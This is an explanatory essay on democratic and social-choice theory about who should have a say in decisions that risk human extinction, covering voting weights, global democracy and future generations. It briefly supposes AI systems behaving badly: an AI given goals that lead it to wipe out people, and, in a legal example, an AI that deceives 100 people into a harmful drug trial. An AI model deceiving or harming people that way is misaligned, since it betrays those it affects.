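# Whose preferences should count in collective decisions about existential risk

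## Decisions that put everyone at risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of these risks are natural, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Others come from decisions made by particular people, such as a president or the head of a research laboratory, that endanger everyone else, including those who had no part in the decision. Whose preferences should count in such decisions is a question for democratic theory, the ethics of risk, and social choice theory, which studies how groups turn many people's views into one decision.

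Most discussions start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly) and their probability. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or would permanently and drastically reduce its potential. By this definition, neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover. A shorter definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, which appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, is a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

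These definitions are less precise than they look. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed them in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and thought it not completely clear what the concept means. One difficulty is deciding which losses are permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, depending on what remains to rebuild with. A greater difficulty is deciding what counts as humanity's "potential". Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes a future in which humans survive but never become a society of technologically enhanced "posthumans". Someone who would rather stay human may see no loss there, and *Democratising Risk* argues that the popular definitions are tied to one vision of the future. People's preferences therefore already affect what counts as a catastrophe. Extinction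 is the clearest case, and most of the arguments about who should decide can be made by considering extinction alone.

Whether a decision counts as an existential risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not be sure.

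Four kinds of decision serve as the main cases:

- Astronomers with a powerful transmitter can send messages to other civilisations, and so reveal Earth's position to a hostile one.
- The leader of a nuclear-armed state can order a strike that sets off an all-out war.
- A government could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would change the climate of every country at once.
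- A company or a state could build a superhuman AI and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe people out.

The four decisions differ in how likely and how final their worst outcomes are, but nobody can opt out of the risk from any of them. A person who thinks skiing is too dangerous can avoid it, and someone who distrusts the local chemical plant can move away, though with some difficulty. Neither option exists when the danger is to the whole planet. Bostrom describes reducing existential risk as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing towards it, and that markets will therefore probably supply too little of it. Likewise, anyone who increases the risk increases it for everyone.

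No one can reverse an existential catastrophe, either. Humanity mostly learns by trial and error, as Ord remarked in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). People usually manage a hazard by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time, but an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

The law normally restrains people who endanger others by making them pay compensation afterwards, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay or demand it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains that this threat stops working when the harm is large enough, because either the award bankrupts whoever has to pay it or the catastrophe has stopped the legal system from working. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existential risks as obviously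 uninsurable, and estimates that insurers could feasibly cover around $20 billion in damages for a leading AI company. Bostrom similarly points out that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of collecting.

The proposed fixes all hold developers financially responsible before a catastrophe occurs. Weil would have courts award extra damages after near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. He concedes that this works poorly if a near miss is unlikely to come first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on collateral that the developer posts in advance, because no legal system would survive the catastrophe to collect the rest. Even where such schemes work, they give the people taking the risk a reason to be careful but don't give anyone else a say in the decision, and having a say beforehand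 is the only way most people could ever influence it.

### Wants, beliefs and gambles

People taking part in a collective decision can express preferences or judgements. A preference is what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparison, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and separates it from matters of fact. A judgement is what a person believes to be true, such as a juror's belief that the defendant is guilty. Wanting to live in a world with superhuman AI rather than one without it is a preference, while believing that building it carries a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone is a judgement, which may be wrong.

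Votes on risky choices mix the two, as a simple expected utility calculation shows. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but in the twentieth century it came to mean a number that represents a person's preferences. The more she prefers an outcome, the higher its utility. In *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the philosopher Rachael Briggs (2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

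Consider a hypothetical vote on a dangerous new technology. Maria assigns a utility of 100 to the world in which it works, 90 to the present world and 0 to extinction. This means she would be indifferent between keeping the present world and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the good outcome and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. She thinks the actual chance of extinction is 5 per cent, so going ahead has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 = 95. That is more than 90, so she votes yes. Tom has the same utilities but thinks the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, which lowers the expected utility to 80, so he votes no. Ines agrees with Maria that the chance is 5 per cent, but she votes no because she gives the present world a utility of 98. Tom and Ines cast the same vote for different reasons. Tom would change his if evidence convinced him that the chance of extinction was below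 10 per cent, but Ines could agree with Maria on every fact and still vote no.

Weil's near-miss damages use the same calculation, in dollars. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial that harms them, and the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim would collect an extra $20 million.

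Aggregation turns the three people's votes into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of individual votes. If a yes is 1 and a no is −1, majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total. The votes of Maria, Tom and Ines add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the decision is no. Under a dictatorship, the collective decision is one particular person's vote, so if Maria is the dictator, the technology goes ahead. The votes alone don't determine which rule to use, so somebody has to choose one and defend it. Two voters can produce four combinations of votes, and a rule can assign yes, no or a tie to each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. For three voters there are 6,561, though most of them are silly.

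Adding up utilities instead would take account of how much each person cares. But Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, wrote that "it seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Maria and Tom each rate the present world at 90 on a scale between their own best and worst outcomes, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Maria would gain more than Tom would lose. Many later theorists, including Amartya Sen, have been more willing to make such comparisons.

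According to the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should choose it over the other. If every living person would rather deflect an incoming asteroid than let it hit, a rule that picks the impact is a bad rule. The principle is harder to defend when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Suppose each man values winning at 100, not fighting at 60 and losing at 0, and thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects a utility of 80 from the duel, so both want it. But no single estimate of the odds could justify both preferences, because each man would need a better than 60 per cent chance of winning the same fight. The principle is therefore arguably more convincing when the outcomes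 are certain, and with existential risk they never are.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) examines proposals to build AI that follows the combined ethical views of society instead of a view chosen by its designers. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, objects that society has no single combined view for a machine to find. The result depends on choices made in three steps: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how those views are identified), and aggregation (how they are combined). He adds that every social choice requires these decisions, with or without AI.

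Astronomers who want to consult humanity before transmitting to a nearby star must decide whether "humanity" means only living adults, or children too, or also people not yet born. They must also choose between a referendum and an opinion survey, which may well give different answers, and decide whether a bare majority is enough. If they consulted nobody, they would still be making a decision about standing, because on Baum's usage they would be giving it to themselves alone. Standing can also be assigned badly in more ordinary cases. One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns its habits from its occupants. Because people outside the car have no standing, it may drive faster and pollute more than they would like.

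Baum argues that a group cannot settle by its own vote who belongs to it, because a vote on who gets to vote already has voters, a ballot and a counting rule that someone chose. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In Arrow's framework, too, the people and the options are fixed before the search for an aggregation rule begins. Designers cannot leave these choices to an AI either, since the choices determine how the AI would work out the answer.

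The suffrage example is also somewhat reassuring, because an electorate that began too narrow eventually widened itself. Baum allows that a social choice process can reconsider its own membership. But this helps only when decisions recur, as elections do. If a single wrong decision can end everything, the people left out of it may never get to take part in a later one.

Whoever sets the terms of a collective decision can set them to suit themselves. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people could bias the result by changing society itself, through fertility policy or even genocide. A less sinister problem is that designers may set the terms without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that attempts to align AI with human values often combine people's values only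 implicitly or indirectly.

### Reasons for asking everyone

Baum finds three justifications for consulting everyone about these choices. The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Democratic theorists develop this idea as the all-affected principle, and American colonists expressed it as "no taxation without representation". The abstention justification appeals to designers who would rather not work through ethical questions and so leave them to society. The wise crowd justification is that many people produce better results than one. Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes when majorities are more reliable than individuals, formalizes this idea. The weakness of this justification, which Baum takes from Bostrom, is that large parts of humanity might have base or evil preferences, in which case a bigger crowd would make the results worse.

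Baum rejects the abstention justification outright, since nobody can consult society without first making ethical choices about standing, measurement and aggregation. He doesn't dismiss the procedural justification, but thinks it gives weak support and little guidance, because designers still impose their views on those three matters and consulting people at most reduces how much they impose. Baum seems to concede a good deal here. People who object that a handful of engineers are deciding for everyone may want exactly that reduction, and would be unlikely to drop the objection because the engineers' influence can't be eliminated.

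Baum sees an inherent tension between the procedural and wise crowd justifications. The claim that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better". The crowd's own views cannot supply it, because then the claim is only that the crowd does well by its own standard. So the standard must come from an ethical view that someone held before asking anyone, and the procedural justification was meant to stop people from imposing such views. Baum leaves open the empirical question of whether crowds do better by a given standard.

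The tension is milder when the crowd supplies factual judgements. Whether a signal to a nearby star would bring an attack has a true answer, so a crowd's judgement can be more or less accurate even if no one has settled what a good future looks like. Maria and Ines, by contrast, accept the same 5 per cent but disagree about whether to take the gamble, and no fact about the technology will show which of them is right.

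## Who is entitled to a say, and how much

Before Maria and Ines could settle their disagreement by a vote, someone would have to decide who gets to vote. That decision can change the result. If a province wants to leave a country, a referendum of the whole country and a referendum of the province may well give opposite results. Holding an earlier referendum on who should vote wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Baum pointed out, that referendum would need voters too. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983.

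Whelan took the problem to show that democracy has limits, and that people should claim less in its name. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks Whelan overlooked the distinction between democracy as a method of making decisions and democracy as an ideal for judging them. A method can't be used to decide who gets to use it in the first place. But someone who holds the ideal can say that an all-male electorate is the wrong one without first winning a vote. To do so, she needs a standard for who should be included, and theorists have mostly defended one of two.

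### Bound by a decision, or affected by it

Under the all-subjected principle, everyone a law binds, and nobody else, should have a say in making it. The reasoning, as the political theorist Laura Valentini explains in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, is that a law restricts people's control over their own lives, and taking part in making it gives some of that control back. She also describes a revision, due mainly to Arash Abizadeh, that extends the principle to everyone the state in fact coerces, whatever their legal status. Otherwise, a state could deny refugees a say by declaring that they are not its legal subjects, and still lock them up.

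Even after this repair, the principle fits existential risk badly. Astronomers who transmit to a nearby star don't give anyone orders, and neither does a company that releases a dangerous AI. The company's compatriots have a say in the laws that allow the release, but those laws don't coerce a farmer in Kenya, whom the release could still kill. Valentini discusses a milder case, in which a state permits nuclear power stations close to its border. The state doesn't command people across the border, but its decision could change their lives far more than a seat belt law would.

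Cases like this lead many theorists to the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, who recently restated the principle, present it as an alternative to starting from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Valentini thinks it needs two restrictions. First, the interests must be important, since a town that closes a street at weekends doesn't owe a vote to everyone who must walk a few hundred metres further. Second, some decisions should not be put to a vote at all. A majority may not vote to enslave people, and in an example from Robert Nozick, a woman has no right to a say in whether the man she loves marries someone else, however much she minds.

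A rule that no majority may gamble with everyone's lives would settle the question only if refusing to gamble were safe. Valentini points out that a decision to keep the existing tax system affects everyone who would have fared differently under another one. Similarly, a government's vote against deflecting an asteroid affects everyone. If every option carries some risk of extinction, the rule prohibits all of them.

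### How far the vote spreads

Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the all-affected principle extends the vote much further than most of its supporters had noticed. Suppose, for example, that the astronomers vote among themselves. If they decide not to transmit, nobody else is affected, so apparently they were right to vote alone. If they decide to transmit, they expose everyone to danger, so everyone should have voted. Who should vote therefore depends on the result, which depends on who votes.

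The way out of this circle is to count everyone whom any option on the ballot might affect. But leaving an option off the ballot also affects people, so the electorate must include everyone whom any possible option might affect. This means that nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted this conclusion, and still held in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that an ideal world would put no limit on who can vote, though it would limit what they vote about.

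Some critics agree that this is the only coherent reading of the principle and conclude that the principle has failed, because it was supposed to set the boundaries. Others try to stop the expansion earlier. Robert Dahl held that people have no claim to a vote in a political unit whose decisions don't significantly affect them. One could also require a reasonable probability of being affected. People on a coast might then have a say over an oil pipeline, since a spill could reach them, while people a thousand miles inland would not. Sarah Song has raised the separate worry that each decision would have its own electorate. Voters would belong to one group for the pipeline and a different one for an airport, and no group would last long enough to learn to govern itself.

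For extinction, most of this dispute is beside the point. The danger reaches every living person on the narrowest reading of "affected", without any appeal to options that nobody put on the ballot. A threshold for significance doesn't exclude anyone either, since few interests are more significant than staying alive. A threshold for probability might, if the risk is small enough, but it would exclude everybody at once. It would also be hard to justify, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people is equivalent to 8,300 expected deaths. And the electorate is the same for every extinction risk, so it doesn't shift from one decision to the next. (Whether it should also include people not yet born is a separate question, which comes later.)

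The position is less simple for measures that reduce the risk. Suppose governments consider a worldwide moratorium on building superhuman AI. If it works, everyone gains the same protection, but most of the lost income falls on the few countries with leading AI companies. Valentini imagines a similar case in which the members of a global climate organisation vote that polluters should pay, and the United States has to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Both decisions affect everyone, but some people have much more at stake. The all-affected principle therefore entitles everyone to a say in both cases, but leaves open whether an American should have the same say as a Peruvian.

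### Equal votes, or votes in proportion to stakes

Equal voice is the principle that everyone entitled to take part in a decision should have the same power over it. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends it on grounds of public equality. He starts from the claim that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what those interests are, and they tend to be biased towards their own. If some people assign extra votes to others based on their own view of who needs them, those who receive fewer have good reason to suspect bias. An equal vote avoids this because everyone, including those who lose, can see that it treats them as equals.

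As Valentini reports, Christiano thinks that equal votes are fair only among people whose interests are at stake to roughly the same degree over time, which he calls sharing a "common world", so he doesn't extend the argument to the whole world. Citizens of one country share enough decisions to meet this condition, but member states of the World Trade Organization don't, since some depend on exports far more than others. Extinction fits the condition fairly well in one respect, because everyone would die. It fits less well over time, because a citizen who loses one vote can expect to win others, and there may be no others after an existential catastrophe.

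Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power "in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes" rather than equal. A person's stake is how much the choice affects her interests, not how strongly she feels about it. Where stakes are roughly equal, as they think they are in national elections, votes should be equal too. They argue that most existing practice already follows this rule, since towns decide local matters, individuals decide where to live, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. They point out that if democracy meant equal power for everyone, the whole world would have to vote on every important question.

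They also think their rule fits Christiano's own premise better than equal votes do. If a whole nation votes on the affairs of one village, it respects all its citizens equally, but not very much. The rule applies to any decision, from scratching one's nose to "pushing the nuclear button". They believe it calls for some kind of world government, because so many decisions now have worldwide effects.

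Their most precise argument is a theorem about a weighted vote between two options, x and y. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under x, and let the function f convert these measurements into social value. If f is concave, each further improvement in a person's life counts for a little less, so helping the badly off has priority. Each person's vote has a weight equal to the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f wins.

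The weights behind x add up to what x's supporters would gain if it were chosen over y, and the weights behind y add up to what y's supporters would lose. So x wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses. Because each option has a single total and a higher total always beats a lower one, majorities cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as they sometimes do under simple majority rule.

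Suppose the moratorium gives everyone in the world 1 unit of benefit from reduced risk but costs each American 3 units, for a net loss of 2. For simplicity, suppose also that f leaves these numbers unchanged. By Worldometer's 2026 figures, Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity. In a representative group of 1,000 people, the proportional rule would give the 958 others a combined weight of 958 in favour and the 42 Americans a combined weight of 84 against, so the moratorium would pass easily. It would fail only if it cost each American about 24 units or more. Under equal votes, it would pass by 958 to 42 however large the cost. The proportional rule therefore protects a minority from a ruinous burden without letting it block the measure over a moderate one, which seems a sensible way to share burdens.

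Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. They are responding to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes accurately would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Valentini adds that supporters of equal votes also need a measure of stakes if they think equal votes are fair only when stakes are equal. Some comparisons of stakes are easy. Nobody can reasonably deny that people in Bangladesh have more at stake in climate policy than people in Britain.

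Stakes are harder to measure for existential risk because their size depends on the probability of disaster, which is often in dispute. In the vote between Maria, Tom and Ines, suppose that their utilities are comparable. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, Maria and Tom each gain 5 from the technology (95 against 90), and Ines loses 3 (95 against 98), so the weights favour going ahead by 10 to 3. If the chance is 20 per cent, all three lose, by 10, 10 and 18. Whoever sets the official probability therefore also sets the weights. Letting each person use their own estimate is no better, since Tom would get twice Maria's weight simply for being more pessimistic.

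A rival scheme avoids measuring stakes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. People would reveal their stakes by how they divided their votes. On a question of survival, though, most people would presumably use many of their votes, since they would have little use for votes saved for afterwards, so the result might be close to equal votes.

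### Does age change the stakes?

People who face the same chance of dying may not have the same amount to lose. For example, a company might want to build an AI that will either kill everyone within the year or produce a treatment that gives each person 10 more years of life. Without the AI, a 20-year-old can expect to live another 60 years and an 80-year-old another 8. If the harm of death is measured by the years a person loses, dying would harm the 20-year-old more than seven times as much.

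On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition, a person's stake is the difference between the options, so it includes the years the treatment could add as well as the years she could lose. At a 20 per cent risk, the younger woman can expect 0.8 × 70 = 56 years if the company goes ahead, which is 4 fewer than she has now. The older woman can expect 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 years, a gain of 6.4. At this level of risk, then, the younger woman has the smaller stake and no claim to more votes. The table gives the same calculation for three levels of risk.

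| Chance that everyone dies | Change for the 20-year-old | Change for the 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | +6.5 years | +9.1 years |
| 20 per cent | −4 years | +6.4 years |
| 40 per cent | −18 years | +2.8 years |

The younger woman should oppose the project once the risk exceeds about 14 per cent, while the older woman should support it up to about 56 per cent. Between those levels they disagree, and the older woman has the larger stake at 20 per cent, but at 40 per cent the younger woman's stake is more than six times as large as hers. The years-lost view therefore supports unequal votes, but we can't use it to decide whose vote should count for more until we settle how large the risk is. Giving priority to the worse off would shift the weights towards the young, since a person who dies at 20 has had much less life than one who dies at 80.

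The other view is that death is equally bad for both women, because each loses everything she has left. That doesn't make their stakes equal either, unless the treatment is also worth the same to both. Ten extra years would more than double the time the older woman has left but add only a sixth to the younger woman's.

Neither view is a good argument for unequal votes in practice. If votes were weighted by remaining years, a 20-year-old with a fatal illness would have less say than a healthy pensioner, and officials would have to tell her so. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to grade adults by moral competence, partly because publicly giving people a low status would hurt them, and the same reason applies to grading them by life expectancy. The 80-year-old may also well vote with her grandchildren in mind, in which case a calculation based on her own 8 years gets her stake wrong.

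### One person one vote, or one state one vote

The nearest thing to a world vote today takes place among governments. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority, and important ones, including recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. (The Security Council works differently, and five of its members have a veto.)

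A simple majority of all the members of the UN General Assembly is 97 states. On Worldometer's figures for 2026, the 97 least populous members, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, have about 285 million people, or 3.4 per cent of the world's 8.30 billion. If each of those governments had the support of only half its people, the majority would represent 1.7 per cent. A two-thirds majority takes 129 states, and the 129 least populous have only about 8.8 per cent of the world's people. The seven most populous members contain 51 per cent of humanity and could lose a vote by 186 to 7. Tuvalu has 9,362 inhabitants and India has 1.48 billion, so one Tuvaluan has as much weight as about 158,000 Indians.

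Defenders of "one state, one vote" can argue that states are self-governing communities, and that small states would otherwise have no protection against large ones. This is a serious argument about trade or borders, where a small country can lose something that its neighbours keep. It is weaker for extinction, because Tuvaluans and Indians would all die, and there are far more Indians.

The UNPA Campaign, which wants a parliamentary assembly at the UN, opposes allocating seats in strict proportion to population because this would marginalise most countries (*To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able…*). It recommends giving larger countries more seats, but fewer per inhabitant. In the models it describes, China would have between 3 and 10 per cent of the seats. A general wish for compromise isn't enough to settle where in that wide range the share should fall.

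In 1946 the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose found a more principled answer, based on how likely a single voter is to change the result. Suppose that everyone in a country of n voters decides independently, as if by tossing a coin. One person's vote makes a difference only if all the others split evenly, which in a large country has a probability of about √(2/(πn)). That is roughly 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million, so having 100 times as many voters makes each one only 10 times less likely to be decisive.

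If each country sends a delegate to a world assembly to vote as its majority wishes, a citizen's power over the final result is her chance of swinging her own country's vote multiplied by her country's chance of swinging the assembly. To give every citizen equal power, each country's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. A country with 100 times the population of another therefore needs only 10 times its power.

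A voter's share of the votes can differ from their power to affect the outcome. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a voter with one vote faces three others with two votes each. Any two of those three have a majority, so the single vote never affects the outcome. The difference is usually small in an assembly with many members, so the table below gives each UN member votes in proportion to the square root of its population, again using Worldometer's figures.

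| | One state one vote | In proportion to population | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 least populous members | 50% | 3% | 17% |
| 7 most populous members | 4% | 51% | 19% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 5% |

Poland lobbied unsuccessfully for square-root weights in the EU's Council of Ministers in 2007. The case for these weights depends heavily on the coin-tossing assumption. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Maaser and Napel (2015) confirmed that square-root weights are right if voters' preferences are independent of one another, but found that proportional weights soon become better if opinion divides along national lines. In that case, people are rarely outvoted at home because they tend to agree with their compatriots, so a large country's delegate speaks for most of its people.

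Penrose's rule is least suitable for the decisions countries have most reason to disagree about, because opinion on these is more likely to follow national borders. Opinion about cooling the planet probably would, if the same programme improved the harvest in one country and ruined it in another. Borders might matter less to what people think about sending a message to the stars.

### Is there a people to ask?

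All these schemes assume that humanity could make a decision together. Many political theorists doubt it, and their slogan is "no global demos, no global democracy", where a demos is the people who govern themselves in a democracy. Valentini finds four different objections in the slogan and tests them by asking whether global democracy is desirable, whether anyone has shown it to be impossible, and whether the world could achieve it without doing terrible things.

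Valentini rejects the objection that global democracy is undesirable because no decisions apply to everyone. She argues that some do, whether people are entitled to a say because they are affected or because they are coerced. Climate change and international finance affect everyone, and border controls coerce everyone by restricting where each person may go. David Miller replies that a border only prevents people from doing something and doesn't force them to do anything. Valentini answers that a tax law also "prevents" people from keeping their whole income, yet nobody thinks this exempts tax from democratic control. Her case is even stronger for decisions about extinction, since extinction would kill everyone.

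She accepts one objection, that global democracy is not feasible now. A democracy needs some trust among its members and some shared principles, such as a commitment to basic rights, and the world has too little of either. Limiting the vote to a single issue doesn't remove the difficulty. In her climate example, she expects that the United States would refuse to comply with the ruling on refugees.

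Others go further and say a global demos could never exist, because people cannot feel solidarity with billions of strangers. Valentini points out that citizens of large democracies already share a government with millions of people they will never meet, and that they seem to need trust more than affection. She also warns against asking for proof that an ideal is feasible before pursuing it. When slavery was everywhere, nobody could have shown how a society would manage without it. The remaining objection is that the transition would do too much harm, as it would if achieving a just world required a third world war. She doesn't think critics have shown this either, and concludes that global democracy is a distant ideal worth pursuing with caution.

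Her defence works better for democracy in general than for existential risk. A distant ideal can guide reforms over a century, but it gives nobody a vote on an AI that a company releases next year. However, some votes about extinction would require less sacrifice than her climate organisation does. Nearly everyone has an interest in survival, and most countries would give up nothing under a ban on transmitting to the stars. Compliance is likely to be the main obstacle when the burden falls on a few, as with an AI moratorium.

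*Post Post-Cold War Democratic Theory* (Culp and Sawyer, 2026) describes growing dissatisfaction with liberal, cosmopolitan approaches to global democracy. But *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) argues that people who dismiss the idea are usually picturing the last stage of the process, such as a second UN chamber with seats allotted by population. Within countries, votes for all came late. The British Reform Acts, which extended the franchise in the nineteenth century, followed long struggles to limit the arbitrary power of kings and make them accountable to others. A president who can order a nuclear strike alone still has the kind of arbitrary power that those earlier struggles sought to limit.

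## Children, future generations and others who cannot vote

A vote of every adult on Earth would leave out many of the people with the most to lose. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, as Baum notes, and a child would lose more years of life in an extinction than most voters would. People not yet born would lose their entire lives, if it makes sense to say they would lose anything.

### Children and their parents

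Children are usually denied the vote on the grounds that they cannot yet make reasoned judgements about politics. Baum thinks the exclusion is arguably unfair in itself, but that it may not matter much as long as parents have a say, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. This is more convincing for schools than for gambles with everyone's lives, where a parent and child can have opposing interests and the parent has only one vote. In the earlier example, a company's AI will either kill everyone or give each person 10 more years. At a 20 per cent risk, a 45-year-old man who now expects another 35 years would gain 1 year on average, while his daughter, who now expects another 75, would lose 7.

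One way to represent children is to give their parents one extra vote for each child. Parents already choose their children's schools and medical treatment, so proxy votes would extend a power they have. But because ballots are secret, no one could check that parents used the extra votes on their children's behalf, and a couple with four children would have six votes while a childless neighbour had one. The extra votes would also make no difference unless parents' views on existential risk differed from those of other voters.

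Lowering the voting age would let young people speak for themselves. Austria and Brazil let people vote at 16, and supporters argue that 16-year-olds can reason about politics as well as many adults, who don't have to pass a test to vote. But if under-15s are a quarter of humanity, each year of age accounts for about 1.7 per cent, so lowering the limit from 18 to 16 would add only about 3 per cent of humanity to the electorate and still exclude everyone under 15.

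In *Representing future generations* (2010), the political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses giving parents extra votes and, more drastically, setting a maximum voting age. He values both mainly because they would signal that representatives should look beyond the present. Neither would do much for people born 300 years from now, who are almost as remote from today's parents and teenagers as from anyone else.

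### Counting the unborn

If births continue at about 130 million a year, roughly the present rate, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, about 16 for each of the 8.3 billion now alive. The ratio would be about 16,000 to 1 over a million years and 16 million to 1 over a billion. None of these periods is absurd, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. If everyone living now and everyone born in the chosen period had an equal vote, the size of the future majority would depend on the length of that period. Even over a thousand years, future people could outvote everyone now alive.

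Without votes, future people depend on the goodwill of the living. Voters care about their children and grandchildren, but Thompson points out that these connections weaken further into the future, and that politicians with a few years in office want results before they leave. In *What Is Sustainable Development?*, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1997) cites tentative evidence that people discount benefits a century away by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, a harm in 100 years matters about a seventh as much as the same harm today. If the rate stayed constant, a harm in 500 years would matter about one twenty-thousandth as much.

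Thompson calls democracy's bias towards the living "presentism". He doesn't think it is entirely bad, because it makes democracies less willing than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal. Someone who voted on behalf of the unborn, who would outnumber the living by 16,000 to 1, could justify almost any sacrifice by the living.

### Neither the present nor the future as dictator

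Chichilnisky proposes two axioms for ranking plans, which together rule out a "dictatorship of the present" and a "dictatorship of the future". She imagines an endless line of generations and describes each plan by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each generation's utility. A criterion for ranking plans is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one plan above another, there is some generation after which no change in utilities can alter that ranking. It is a dictatorship of the future if the utilities of any finite number of generations make no difference to the ranking.

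With a fixed number of generations, N, each could have a weight of 1/N, but this weight shrinks to zero as N grows without limit, so equal weights fail here too. Economists usually discount instead, giving each generation less weight than the one before.

Suppose each generation counts half as much as the one before, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Plan A gives seven generations a utility of 0.9, after which humanity goes extinct. Plan B gives every generation 0.8 forever. Over the first seven generations, A is ahead by about 0.10, while all later generations together have a weight of only 1/128, or about 0.008. So A wins, and would still win if every later generation under B had a perfect life. A lower discount rate only moves the cut-off further into the future.

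Judging plans by their long-run average has the opposite fault. Plan C leaves seven generations in misery, with a utility of 0, so that everyone afterwards can have 0.81. Its long-run average is higher than B's, and would still be higher if the misery lasted for seven thousand generations. Always favouring the worst-off generation also has a drawback. The economist Geir Asheim notes that it may perpetuate poverty, presumably because a poor generation could never make itself poorer to help a richer one.

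Chichilnisky proved that a criterion can satisfy both axioms if it adds a discounted sum to a term for the long run. She also proved that, under standard assumptions of continuity and independence, every criterion that satisfies them has this form:

W(u) = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u)

Here u₁ is the first generation's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. The weights λ are all positive and have a finite sum, and φ(u) depends only on utility in the long run. If utility settles at a steady level, φ(u) is that level multiplied by a constant. In the last column of the table, the discounted sum gets 80 per cent of the weight and the long-run level gets 20 per cent.

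| Plan | Discounted sum | Long-run level | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 for seven generations, then extinction | 0.89 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B: 0.8 forever | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: 0 for seven generations, then 0.81 forever | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

Plan B now comes first. But the long run's 20 per cent weight was an arbitrary choice, and if it were less than about 10 per cent, A would beat B again. The axioms require that the future have some influence but don't specify how much, so they don't determine how to divide power between the living and the unborn.

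The model also fits extinction poorly. It gives each generation one number, whatever its size, and assumes that the line of generations never ends. Chichilnisky accepts that life on Earth will end. If every plan ends eventually, φ(u) is 0 for all of them, and only the discounted sum remains. She answers with a theorem about renewable resources. As the number of generations grows, the best plan that treats them all equally stays closer and closer to the level at which her own criterion would settle. This supports using her criterion for forests and fish stocks, but gives less support for using it to judge a gamble that could itself reduce the number of generations.

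Chichilnisky later presented her criterion as equivalent to ordinary discounting with an added constraint that humanity must survive in the long run (*Avoiding extinction*, 2009). It isn't obvious what this constraint requires when every option carries some chance of extinction.

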